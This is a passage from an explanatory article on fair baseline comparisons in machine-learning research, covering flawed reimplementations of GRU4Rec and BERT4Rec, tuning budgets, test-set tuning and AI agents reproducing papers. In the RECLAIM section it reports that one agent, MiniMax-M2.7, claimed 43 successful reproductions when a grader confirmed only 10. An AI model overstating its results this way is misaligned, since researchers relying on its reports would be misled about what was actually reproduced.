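| Official, recall@20 | 0.680 | 0.529 | 0.295 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | −2% | −11% | −4% | −23% | −13% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | −6% | −13% | −7% | −36% | −20% |
| Recpack | −9% | −17% | −21% | −51% | −33% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | −43% | −61% | −87% | −91% | −94% |
| GRU4REC-pytorch | −83% | −81% | −79% | −88% | −91% |

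Three of the versions also offer GRU4Rec's other main loss, BPR-max. With it, recall was 1% to 19% lower than the official code's for Torch-GRU4Rec, 5% to 39% lower for Recpack, and 63% to 99% lower for GRU4REC-pytorch. On Yoochoose, GRU4REC-pytorch ranked the right product in its top 20 in 0.9% of cases, compared with 68% for the official code.

These losses are large enough to reverse the result of a comparison. A new model with a recall of 0.40 on Diginetica would score 22% higher than Recpack's GRU4Rec but 18% lower than the official one.

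Hidasi and Czapp also separated the effect of bugs from that of missing features. They repaired the faulty versions as an experienced user might, and turned off the features in the official code that each version lacked. On Diginetica, the official recall fell from 0.487 to 0.297 without the features that GRU4REC-pytorch lacks. The repaired GRU4REC-pytorch reached 0.286 and the unrepaired one 0.046. The missing features accounted for 0.190 of the gap and the repaired bugs for 0.240, leaving 0.011 unexplained. A careful user who fixed all those bugs would still have had a baseline with 41% lower recall than the official version.

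Some reimplementations were also too slow to train properly. One pass through Rees46, the largest dataset, took about 6 minutes with the official code and 34 hours with KerasGRU4Rec. A user with limited hardware would have had to use less data, train for less time or try fewer settings.

Hidasi and Czapp tuned the settings on the official code, so a reimplementation tuned separately might have lost less, though tuning can hardly explain a loss of 90%. They also studied only one algorithm. They suspect that the problem is widespread, because these errors occurred even though GRU4Rec is fairly simple and anyone can check a copy against the official code. They can't count the affected papers, since most papers don't name the implementation they used.

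They advise using the official code or validating another version against it, and stating in the paper which version was used. A popular version still needs to be validated. GRU4REC-pytorch was among the more popular versions on GitHub, and Torch-GRU4Rec was less popular.

### BERT4Rec and the length of training

Even the original code can produce a weak baseline if training stops too early. BERT4Rec applies BERT's method to recommendation by hiding some items in a user's history and learning to fill them in. The BERT4Rec paper reported that the model beat SASRec, a slightly older transformer that predicts each item from the earlier ones, on all four datasets tested.

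Later papers disagreed on whether BERT4Rec or SASRec performs better. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2022) found 134 comparisons in 40 papers. BERT4Rec won 64% of them and SASRec 24%, and in the rest the winner depended on the metric.

To find out why, Petrov and Macdonald ran the three BERT4Rec implementations used in these papers, each with its default settings. On MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, BERT4Rec's published recall@10 was 0.697. The original code reached 0.522 and the version in the RecBole library 0.456, while SASRec reached 0.637. Anyone who ran the original BERT4Rec code unchanged would therefore have found that SASRec was better on this dataset.

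By default, the original BERT4Rec code stops after 400,000 training steps. On MovieLens-1M, it needed about 15 times as much training to come within 5% of the published recall, which took almost 11 hours instead of less than one. To do the same for NDCG@10, it needed about 30 times as much, or 21 hours. The BERT4Rec paper does not report how long the model was trained. Petrov and Macdonald also wrote their own version, which stops when the validation loss has not improved for 200 passes through the data. It matched the published recall on three of the four datasets.

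None of the versions reached the published score on the fourth dataset, Beauty. Petrov and Macdonald tried settings meant for that dataset, up to 16 times more training and the original evaluation code, but their best result was still 23% too low. Too little training therefore does not fully explain the gap between reproduced and published scores.

Petrov and Macdonald then compared their fully trained BERT4Rec with MovieLens-1M results from four other papers. Its recall@10 was 0.282 on a test that ranks all films, which is harder than ranking the right film among 100 others.

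| Best model in the paper | Its recall@10 | BERT4Rec in the same paper | Gain over that BERT4Rec | Gain over the fully trained BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRec | 0.294 | 0.132 | +123% | +4% |
| GRU4Rec+ | 0.224 | 0.160 | +40% | −21% |
| NOVA-BERT | 0.286 | 0.252 | +13% | +2% |
| LightSANs | 0.228 | 0.221 | +3% | −19% |

The last column uses copied scores, so differences in protocol may explain part of the gap. But the BERT4Rec scores in these papers are 10% to 53% below the fully trained model's, about the same shortfall as with the default code, so the papers probably compared their models with an undertrained BERT4Rec.

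### Checking a rebuilt model with three numbers

Researchers can catch such problems by first running the rebuilt model on a test for which a published score exists. The check uses three numbers:

- A is the published score.
- B is the rebuilt model's score under the original protocol.
- C is the rebuilt model's score under the new protocol, the one used for the new model.

B − A measures the reproduction error, and C − B measures the effect of the protocol. If N is the new model's score under the new protocol, its distance from the published score is

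$$N - A = (N - C) + (C - B) + (B - A).$$

Only N − C compares two models under the same conditions, and the comparison is fair only if B is close to A. The BERT4Rec results on MovieLens-1M show why. In this table, the original protocol ranks the right film among 101 films, and the new protocol ranks it among all 3,416.

| | Fully trained version | Original code with default settings |
|---|---|---|
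| A, published | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| B, original protocol | 0.698 | 0.522 |
| C, new protocol | 0.282 | 0.152 |
| B − A | 0.001 | −0.176 |
| C − B | −0.415 | −0.370 |

DuoRec scores 0.294 under the new protocol, far below BERT4Rec's published 0.697 only because the test is harder. It beats the fully trained BERT4Rec by 0.012. Against BERT4Rec trained with the default code, it gains 0.142 and seems to almost double the baseline's performance. The undertraining can be detected from B, which is a quarter lower than the published score, but not from N or C.

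The protocol can also change how the baselines rank. On Steam, a video game dataset, the recall of RecBole's BERT4Rec was 33% lower than a simple older method's when the test ranked the right game among 101 games, but 86% higher when the test ranked all games. A researcher therefore can't measure C − B for one model and apply it to the others.

How close the rebuilt model's score has to be to the published one depends on the claim. Petrov and Macdonald counted a replication as successful if it came within 5% of the published value, because scores of the same network can vary by a few percent between random seeds. That margin is reasonable for checking whether a model works as described, but too loose for claiming a small improvement over it. BERT4Rec's published NDCG@10 on Steam was 5.3% higher than SASRec's, so a replication of BERT4Rec could lose nearly all of that lead and still count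 as successful.

### When the rebuilt model misses the published score

If B is well below A, either the test setup or the rebuilt model may be wrong. Running another model with released weights and a known score can show which. When Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt the model that finds flaws in tissue slides, their copy scored well below the published result, but the rival GrandQC scored almost the same as in the original paper. So the test setup was probably close to the original, and the shortfall came from the rebuilding. The earlier model's paper may also report other numbers to compare, such as the number of weights, the size of the dataset after filtering or the training loss.

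Sometimes the rebuilt model still scores below the published result. The published score could come from a lucky seed, an unreported step or leaked test data, but a failed reconstruction doesn't prove any of these, because the copy may still contain a mistake. Which claims about a new model are justified then depends on its score under the original protocol.

- If it beats A, it also beats B, so the gain doesn't depend on which of the two is right.
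- If it lies between B and A, the new model beats the copy, and whether it would beat the original remains unknown.
- If nobody can run the original protocol, for example because the data are private, there is no B. The new model can then only claim a gain over "our reimplementation" of the baseline.

Adding A − B to C doesn't correct it, as the BERT4Rec results show. The default code fell short of the fully trained version by 0.176 under the original protocol and by 0.130 under the new one, but the relative shortfall grew from 25% to 46%. A large A − B is a reason to doubt the size of the gain, but it can't be used to calculate what the gain should have been.

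A rebuilt model that scores higher than published needs an explanation too. Gundersen and colleagues cite a review of language research in which repeated experiments came out worse than the originals more often than better. The copy may have trained for longer or had better settings, in which case it is a stronger baseline and the new model should have to beat it. But the copy may also have seen test examples during training, or its test may be easier because a filter removed hard cases. To tell these causes apart, a group can run a second known baseline in the same setup. If both score higher than published, the cause is probably the data or the protocol, but if only the rebuilt model does, the cause is more likely its training.

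### What predicts a successful reproduction

Gundersen and colleagues made 22 attempts to reproduce papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and had far more success with those that came with code. They ran into 20 types of problem, 69 times in total.

| Problem | Papers affected | Share of these that they failed to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Published dataset differs from the version online | 5 | 100% |
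| No description of the training, validation and test split | 4 | 100% |
| Preprocessed data not shared | 4 | 80% |
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 60% |
| Experiment settings or hyperparameters not shared | 6 | 30% |
| Code for the method, but not for the experiments | 5 | 20% |

Problems with the data were the most damaging. Poorly documented or incomplete code did little harm as long as some of it was available in readable form. This makes sense because someone who has the code can look up an unclear detail, but code alone doesn't help if the data is different.

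The sample is too small to be sure about the effect of individual problems. Reproduction failed for 11 of the 22 papers, including all five with a dataset mismatch. If a mismatch had no effect, the probability that all five would be among the failures is about 1.8%. That is suggestive for a single problem but weak evidence after examining 20 problems. The limit of 40 hours per paper also affected the results, since time ran out on 12 of the 22.

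Contacting the authors may also help. Gundersen and colleagues, who did not try this themselves, report that the success rate of Edward Raff's reimplementations rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted authors. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Raff adds that he analyzed 26 features of each paper and that the number of authors made no significant difference.

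However, Raff and Farris (2022) argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that shared code lets authors leave gaps in their papers and lets readers overlook them. Their main example is word2vec, a famous 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. The code carries out different steps from those the paper describes, and it took six years for anyone to document this publicly. Raff and Farris think that without the code, failed attempts to rebuild word2vec would have forced its authors to correct the description sooner. They acknowledge that this is an opinion and that they don't know how to test it well.

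Their argument matters for baselines because rerunning the released code gives the score of the program that produced the published result, while rebuilding the model from the paper tests whether the described method is enough to get that result. For a fair comparison of scores, the released code is the safer choice, provided that somebody checks it against A. The BERT4Rec code shows that even the original program needs this check.

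### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, can now do much of this work. The easiest case is a paper with code and data. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives an agent both and asks it to run the code and answer questions about the results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% of the hardest set of tasks and GPT-5 solved 26.7%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected errors in 15 CORE-Bench tasks, dealt with 20 that allowed shortcuts, and added new ones. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version.

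Part of that progress came from the software that connects the model to its tools. With Codex CLI, a newer program of this kind, GPT-5 solved 84.6% of the corrected tasks. Nadgir and colleagues also found that agents succeeded more often when they repaired the original code (95.2% of 269 cases) than when they abandoned it and wrote their own (67.8% of 59 cases).

Rebuilding a model without its code is harder. OpenAI's *PaperBench* tests agents on this with 20 machine-learning papers from 2024, grading 8,316 small tasks by criteria written with the papers' authors. The best agent in the original tests averaged 21%. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, reported scores of 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. Scores depend on agent software and test settings, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but agents have clearly become much better at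 this. PaperBench gives partial credit, so a score of 93 doesn't mean that the agent reached the published numbers in 93% of the papers.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a baseline requires. For each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, the researchers chose one published result in advance, and the agent had to reach it within a tolerance by running its own experiment. Another language model checked the logs and outputs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders (F1 of 0.82).

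| What the authors had released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates probably understate what the best agents can do. Runs seldom failed for lack of computing power, since the agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents usually ran the original authors' code, and when they had to rebuild a component, they checked it against a number in the paper before training at full scale.

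Agents' own reports can't replace this check. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed 10. In another 76 runs, the agents followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, the seed, the hardware or the paper caused these misses, because no human reproduced the same results on their machines.

Independent attempts to reproduce a paper can also disagree. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes a challenge in which volunteers' agents tried to reproduce the main claims of every paper at that year's conference. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that agents examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. A group that relies on an agent's copy of a baseline should therefore have at least two copies built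 separately and compare each with the published score.

The gap between understanding a method and implementing it may be wider in other sciences. In *PRBench* (2026), a test on physics papers, agents understood the methods better than they implemented them. The best agent scored 34%, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish.

These results weaken the argument that rerunning baselines costs too much, at least for models that need little computing. A run in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues cost $12.21 on average, and a confirmed reproduction cost $66. If runs cost the same for papers without code, where 13 of 132 succeeded, each success cost about $124. Agents also saved researchers time in a small experiment by Nadgir and colleagues. Five people reproduced results from 20 papers, and sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one. The agents did 19 of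 25 sessions without help. The five people were co-authors of the study, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct.

The argument still holds for models whose pretraining takes thousands of GPU-hours, since an agent doesn't reduce that compute. Salunkhe and colleagues included only results that needed at most 96 GPU-hours, and success fell as the required compute grew. Running more attempts doesn't guarantee a faithful copy, because an agent can repeat the same mistake.

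It is now reasonable to expect authors to try rerunning smaller baselines and to report A, B and C, even if the attempt fails. Once the code is right, they would still have to search for good hyperparameters. Agents that learned from the original code during training have an unfair advantage on a benchmark, but that knowledge is useful to someone who only needs a faithful baseline.

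## Tuning the baseline as carefully as the new model

Both the new model and the baseline need tuning for a new test, even if the baseline is a faithful copy. Researchers call the tuning effort for each model its search budget and measure it in trials (single training runs with one combination of settings) or computing time.

### Why more trials raise a score

Suppose two methods are equally good. A trial with randomly chosen settings gives either method a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 80. The expected best score of $n$ trials is then

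$$70 + 10\cdot\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 75 for one trial, 78.3 for five and 79.8 for fifty. A group that runs the baseline once and its own method fifty times will report a gain of 4.8 points on average, although the methods are identical. The new model really does score almost 80 with the settings the group found, but so would the baseline after the same search. Five trials for the baseline would already shrink the gap to 1.5 points, because the first few trials bring most of the benefit.

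To make the budget visible, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that authors report the best validation score they could expect from any number of trials up to the number they ran. This takes no extra experiments if they chose the settings at random. With the scores of $B$ trials sorted from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_B$, the estimate for $n$ trials is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\cdot\frac{i^n-(i-1)^n}{B^n}.$$

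Say that five trials of a simple model gave scores of 77, 78, 78, 79 and 80, and five trials of a complex model gave 60, 66, 74, 80 and 85. For two trials the weights are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 twenty-fifths, so the complex model can expect

$$\frac{1\cdot 60+3\cdot 66+5\cdot 74+7\cdot 80+9\cdot 85}{25}=78.1.$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is a little too low on average. The formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so it may count the same trial twice. Their corrected version averages the best score over all sets of $n$ different trials. For $n = 2$, five trials form ten pairs. The better score is 85 in four of them, 80 in three, 74 in two and 66 in one, which gives an average of 79.4.

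| Trials | Simple model, original formula | Complex model, original formula | Simple model, corrected | Complex model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 79.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 80.0 | 85.0 |

The simple model is the better choice with a budget of one trial, and the complex model is better with three. At two trials, the formulas rank the models differently because the bias is larger for the model whose scores vary more. Tang and colleagues found this kind of reversal in simulations based on real document classification results. They also found that the usual confidence intervals around the original curve fail at larger budgets. By 20 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

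Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network was ahead after that. The best trial reached 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Another experiment compared three ways of feeding words into a classifier, and each was the best choice for some amount of computing time between under two hours and ten days. Reporting one score per model hides these changes in ranking, and readers could rarely reconstruct them. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

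### Simple recommenders against neural ones

Research on recommender systems became the standard example of how neglected baselines can mislead a field. Between 2015 and 2018, neural networks displaced older methods at its leading conferences, and nearly every paper claimed a gain. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 of these papers and could reproduce seven with the original code and data. For six of the seven, simple methods tuned for the study often outperformed the neural one.

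One of those simple methods recommends products similar to what a customer already bought. If $a$ customers bought one product, $b$ bought another and $c$ bought both, the similarity of the products is

$$s = \frac{c}{\sqrt{ab}+h},$$

where $h$ is a setting called the shrink term. With $h = 0$, two products whose only buyer is the same person have a similarity of 1, and so do two products that share all of their 100 buyers. With $h = 10$ the similarities are 0.09 and 0.91, so the method stops trusting coincidences. A group that leaves out the term gets a much cruder recommender under the same name.

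That happened in the comparison for CMN, a neural method from 2018. The CMN paper included the product-similarity method without a shrink term and did not describe how the baselines were tuned. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave each baseline 35 trials and kept the published settings for CMN. The table shows how often the right item was among the top five.

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
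|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |
| Similar products | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.382 |
| Similar customers | 0.821 | 0.689 | 0.351 |
| Random walk between customers and products | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.351 |
| Most popular products for everyone | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.543 |

All three personalised baselines beat CMN on two datasets, though some margins are small. On the third dataset, CMN beat all three but clearly lost to a list of bestsellers, a baseline that the CMN paper did not include.

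In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) examined 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural models, and the other was clearly better on only one dataset. Each baseline was now tuned with 50 trials. All but one of the neural models again kept their published settings, which the researchers defend on the grounds that their data and tests matched those in the original papers.

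This is reasonable, since the authors of a new method have every incentive to tune it, but nobody knows how many trials most of them ran. The audit therefore shows that the published gains depended on weak or missing baselines. It can't show that the simple methods would still win if somebody searched just as hard for better neural settings, and it says nothing about neural recommenders published since 2018. (The errors also ran in the other direction, as with the undertrained copies of BERT4Rec.)

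A weak baseline can distort later comparisons. If a neural method beats only badly tuned simple methods, and later authors compare their models only with other neural methods, a series of papers can report gains without beating a well-tuned simple method.

### Speed at equal accuracy

In physics, the baseline is often a conventional program, and the claimed gain is speed. Scientists simulate the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which relate changes in space to changes in time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and time into steps, and machine-learning researchers train networks to produce similar answers faster.

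A numerical solver can trade accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid. In a simple two-dimensional solver, the work is proportional to the number of grid points times the number of time steps, and doubling the grid spacing usually allows time steps twice as long. Going from 64 × 64 points to 8 × 8 therefore cuts the work by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. If a network is about as accurate as the solver on the 8 × 8 grid but is timed against the solver on the 64 × 64 grid, the reported speed-up can be in the hundreds, even though the solver could have had the same speed-up on the coarser grid.

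McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two conditions for a fair comparison. It must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional solver must be an efficient one for the equation. They searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed with that of a standard solver, and found 82. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of the two conditions, 2 were doubtful and 14 used a strong baseline. The papers with strong baselines tended to claim smaller gains.

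They also redid the comparison for ten of the papers, mostly highly cited ones. The stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the paper's own baseline in nine of them, and it outperformed the machine-learning solver in seven. These results are better evidence than the 79%, which depends on two experts' judgement about which solvers count as efficient, although the experts gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The ten papers were not a random sample, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

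### Settings at test time in language models

Some settings still affect a language model's results after training has ended. The evaluator chooses the wording and format of the prompt, the number of solved examples in it, the maximum length of the answer, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The evaluator also writes the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the model writes "the answer is one half" and the program accepts only "1/2" in a box, a correct solution is marked wrong.

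These settings became important in 2025, when several groups reported surprising results with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts maths problems and a reward strengthens whatever it did in successful attempts. The groups claimed that models improved even with random rewards, no outside reward, or only a single training problem.

In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers of this type and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developers or independent evaluators had. In some cases, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in other groups' tests.

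*Spurious Rewards* reported that its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Training with random rewards added 21.4 points, rewards for correctly formatted answers added 16.4, and rewards for correct answers added 28.8. Other groups measured about 64% for the same starting model on the same problems. Starting from 64%, the gain is about 6 points from random rewards and about 1 point from format rewards.

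But this subtraction mixes two test setups. A reader of the post objected that Chandak and colleagues had not rescored the trained models with the better setup.

| | Setup in the paper | Better setup |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 64% |
| After training with random rewards | 70% | not measured |

If the better setup adds 15 points to every model, the trained model would score 85% and the 21-point gain would stand. If training mainly taught the model to answer in the format the paper's setup required, the better setup would add nothing to its score and the gain would be 6 points. The existing scores fit both cases. Chandak and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained weights, so they couldn't test the trained model with the better setup. Their post is therefore good evidence that the papers didn't establish an improvement in reasoning, but it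 doesn't show that the methods fail.

The reader had also doubted the 64% because Qwen's developers had published 55.4% for the model. But that score was for the full MATH collection, and MATH-500 contains only 500 of its problems.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) used one setup to score starting models and trained models whose weights were available, with the best sampling settings for each. Changing the temperature alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points on small tests. Cutting answers short also lowered scores.

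Reinforcement learning still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before training and between 76.5% and 79.4% in three trained versions. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over a small DeepSeek model on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. On MATH-500, the starting model scored 84.9% and the three OpenRS models scored between 84.1% and 85.1%. The low starting scores don't discredit the whole approach, because reinforcement learning on correct rewards does improve some models a good deal.

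Using the same prompt for every model can also favor some models over others. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without the chat format used in that training, while base models, which have had no such training, may do better with a bare question. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and similar settings separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across all tests.

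### When weak rewards seem to work

In *Mirage or Method?*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked when the surprising results hold. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and a Llama model of similar size with several kinds of reward, and scored all versions the same way. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, the SynLogic logic puzzles and the operation puzzles in KOR-Bench.

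| Reward in training | MATH-500 | SynLogic | KOR-Bench, operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.8% | 1.5% | 27.2% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 42.6% | 82.4% |
| Random | 57.5% | 10.2% | 53.6% |
| Always for wrong answers | 57.0% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

Correct rewards helped on all the tasks. Random and wrong rewards helped on maths and the operation puzzles but did little or nothing for the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how well the model could already do the task, measured by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. If a model often finds the answer in some attempt, almost any training can bring that ability out, but a model that can't do the task needs accurate rewards. Random rewards lowered the MATH-500 score of Llama, which was weaker at maths, from 32.5% to 26.8%.

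Another group had suggested that Qwen does well because it memorised the test questions. Given the first 80% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 40% of the time. It never did so for the operation puzzles, where weak rewards also helped, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

The starting score is again a problem, though. Wu and colleagues measured 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 without examples in the prompt, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model. Every MATH-500 score in the table for random or wrong rewards is below 64.6%, and the score for correct rewards is above it. The ranking of the rewards is sound, because Wu and colleagues scored them all the same way. But on MATH-500, changing the test setup raises the untrained model's score by more than training with random or wrong rewards does.

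### Giving the baseline the same improvements

Researchers sometimes tune the baseline's numerical settings but give an improvement only to their own method. One example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature corresponds to an understandable concept. If they do, probes that use these features might learn better from few or noisy examples.

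In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder probes improve results when added to a set of ordinary probes. They used 113 datasets and five kinds of ordinary probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each. For each dataset, they picked the probe with the best validation score, as a practitioner would, and recorded its test score. They did this first with only the ordinary probes and then with the sparse autoencoder probes added. The sparse autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

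An earlier study by other researchers found a small advantage for probes based on autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce that advantage. Their first probes read only the last token of a text, and the autoencoder probe beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the autoencoder probe use its strongest signal from any token, its win rate against the same baselines rose to 19.6% (on 60 datasets). They then built an ordinary probe that could also draw on all tokens, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins came from reading the whole text, which an ordinary probe can also do.

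These results cover only probing, mainly on one language model, with the core results repeated on a second. Kantamneni and colleagues note that someone may still find a better way to build probes from autoencoders, and they ask that baselines get equivalent effort if that happens.

Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, tested one classification pipeline on 95 datasets of images, sound, text, molecules and other data, after converting each to lists of numbers. In an early version of the study, the pipeline beat an untuned linear classifier baseline by 41 points on three audio datasets. Those gains disappeared when Lafrance added XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, with 50 tuning trials on the same inputs. Of the 35 datasets in the main comparison, 30 ended with no real gain and 5 kept an average gain of 12.6 points. Lafrance didn't tune the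 pipeline for individual datasets, so the gains on those five did not come from more tuning than the baseline received.

### Tuning on the test set

Some groups choose their settings by the test score, which breaks the rule that the test set should not influence the model. This often happens because organisers withhold the official test answers, so researchers tune on the validation data and also report scores on it.

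Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much a model's test score rises when its settings are chosen by test score instead of validation score. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five small image, signal and text benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, chose one by its validation score and one by its test score, and compared their test scores. Choosing by the test score added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

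Inflation of that size still matters if it affects only one side of a comparison. On RTE, RoBERTa scored 73.62% and a small DeBERTaV3 scored 73.08% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuned on the test set, they scored 74.88% and 74.65%. RoBERTa is ahead both times, but a paper that tuned only DeBERTaV3 on the test set would report DeBERTaV3 ahead by about a point. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on test data and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models changed rank. When they tuned all models on test data, 2 changed rank, and in both cases the models that swapped places were too close to tell apart.

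A group that compares its model with a published score therefore has to find out how the earlier group chose its settings. If the earlier group used the test set, the fair options are to tune the baseline again on validation data or to tune both models on the test set and say so. Every model in the study had the same 30 random trials, so its reassuring result about rankings doesn't cover comparisons where one side searched the test set much longer. Search methods that learn from earlier trials might also inflate scores more than random search.

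Choosing among many versions of a method has the same effect. Lafrance's pipeline won or tied on 94.3% of the 35 main datasets when the best version was picked by test score, but on 77.1% when it was picked by validation score, which is the result a user would get.

### Equal tuning for unequal methods

The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of trials, but some methods take much longer per trial. In the film-review experiment, one trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics card. Ten trials each would take 16 seconds for logistic regression and six and a half minutes for the network, and in that longer time logistic regression could run 250 trials.

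Methods also differ in how many settings they have. With three candidate values per setting, a method with two settings has 9 combinations and a method with six has 729. Nine trials cover every combination for the first method but only about 1% for the second. Kantamneni and colleagues gave each kind of probe ten trials, which is plenty for a method whose only setting is the number of neighbours, but few for XGBoost, for which they varied eight settings.

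Past experience with a model is a part of its tuning budget that usually goes uncounted. Thousands of people have used a popular baseline, and they know which hyperparameter ranges are worth searching. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure this experience, and conclude that there may be no simple way to compare such a baseline fairly with a new model. They suggest matching the claim to the tuning budgets instead.

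- If both models had similar budgets, the authors can say which one is better at that budget.
- If the new model wins with the smaller budget, the claim stands, because more trials would only help the new model.
- If the new model wins with the larger budget, the gain may come from the model, the search or both, and the authors have to tune the baseline further before they can credit the model.

In the last case they can keep adding trials until the baseline's expected best score stops rising. After that, matching the number of trials exactly matters little, since extra trials would hardly change the baseline's score. They also need to check that the best value of each setting lies inside the range they searched. If the best learning rate is the lowest one they tried, a lower one might be better, and the score may have stopped rising only because the range was too narrow.

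When a baseline takes too much computing time to tune as thoroughly as the new model, authors can still report the number of tuning trials, the search ranges and the computing time for every row of the table, including their own. A method that wins after three trials but loses after fifty is a sensible choice for someone who can run only three.

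## Accuracy, recall and F1 when one class is rare

Even a baseline with the right data, code and tuning can look better or worse than it is if its score comes from a test set with a different share of positive examples. Positives are the class of interest, such as sick patients or fraudulent payments, and they are often rare. Their share of the test set, called prevalence, depends on how researchers collected and filtered the data. Most common metrics change with prevalence even if the model behaves the same.

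### The four counts

A classifier that answers yes or no has four possible outcomes, and together their counts form the confusion matrix.

| | Model says positive | Model says negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Negative example | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual metrics combine these counts in different ways.

| Metric | Formula |
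|---|---|
| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/(TP+FN+FP+TN)$ |
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ |
| False-positive rate | $FP/(FP+TN)$ |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ |
| F1 | $2\,TP/(2\,TP+FP+FN)$ |
| Balanced accuracy | $(\text{recall}+1-\text{false-positive rate})/2$ |
| Matthews correlation | $\dfrac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(FN+TN)(TP+FN)(FP+TN)}}$ |

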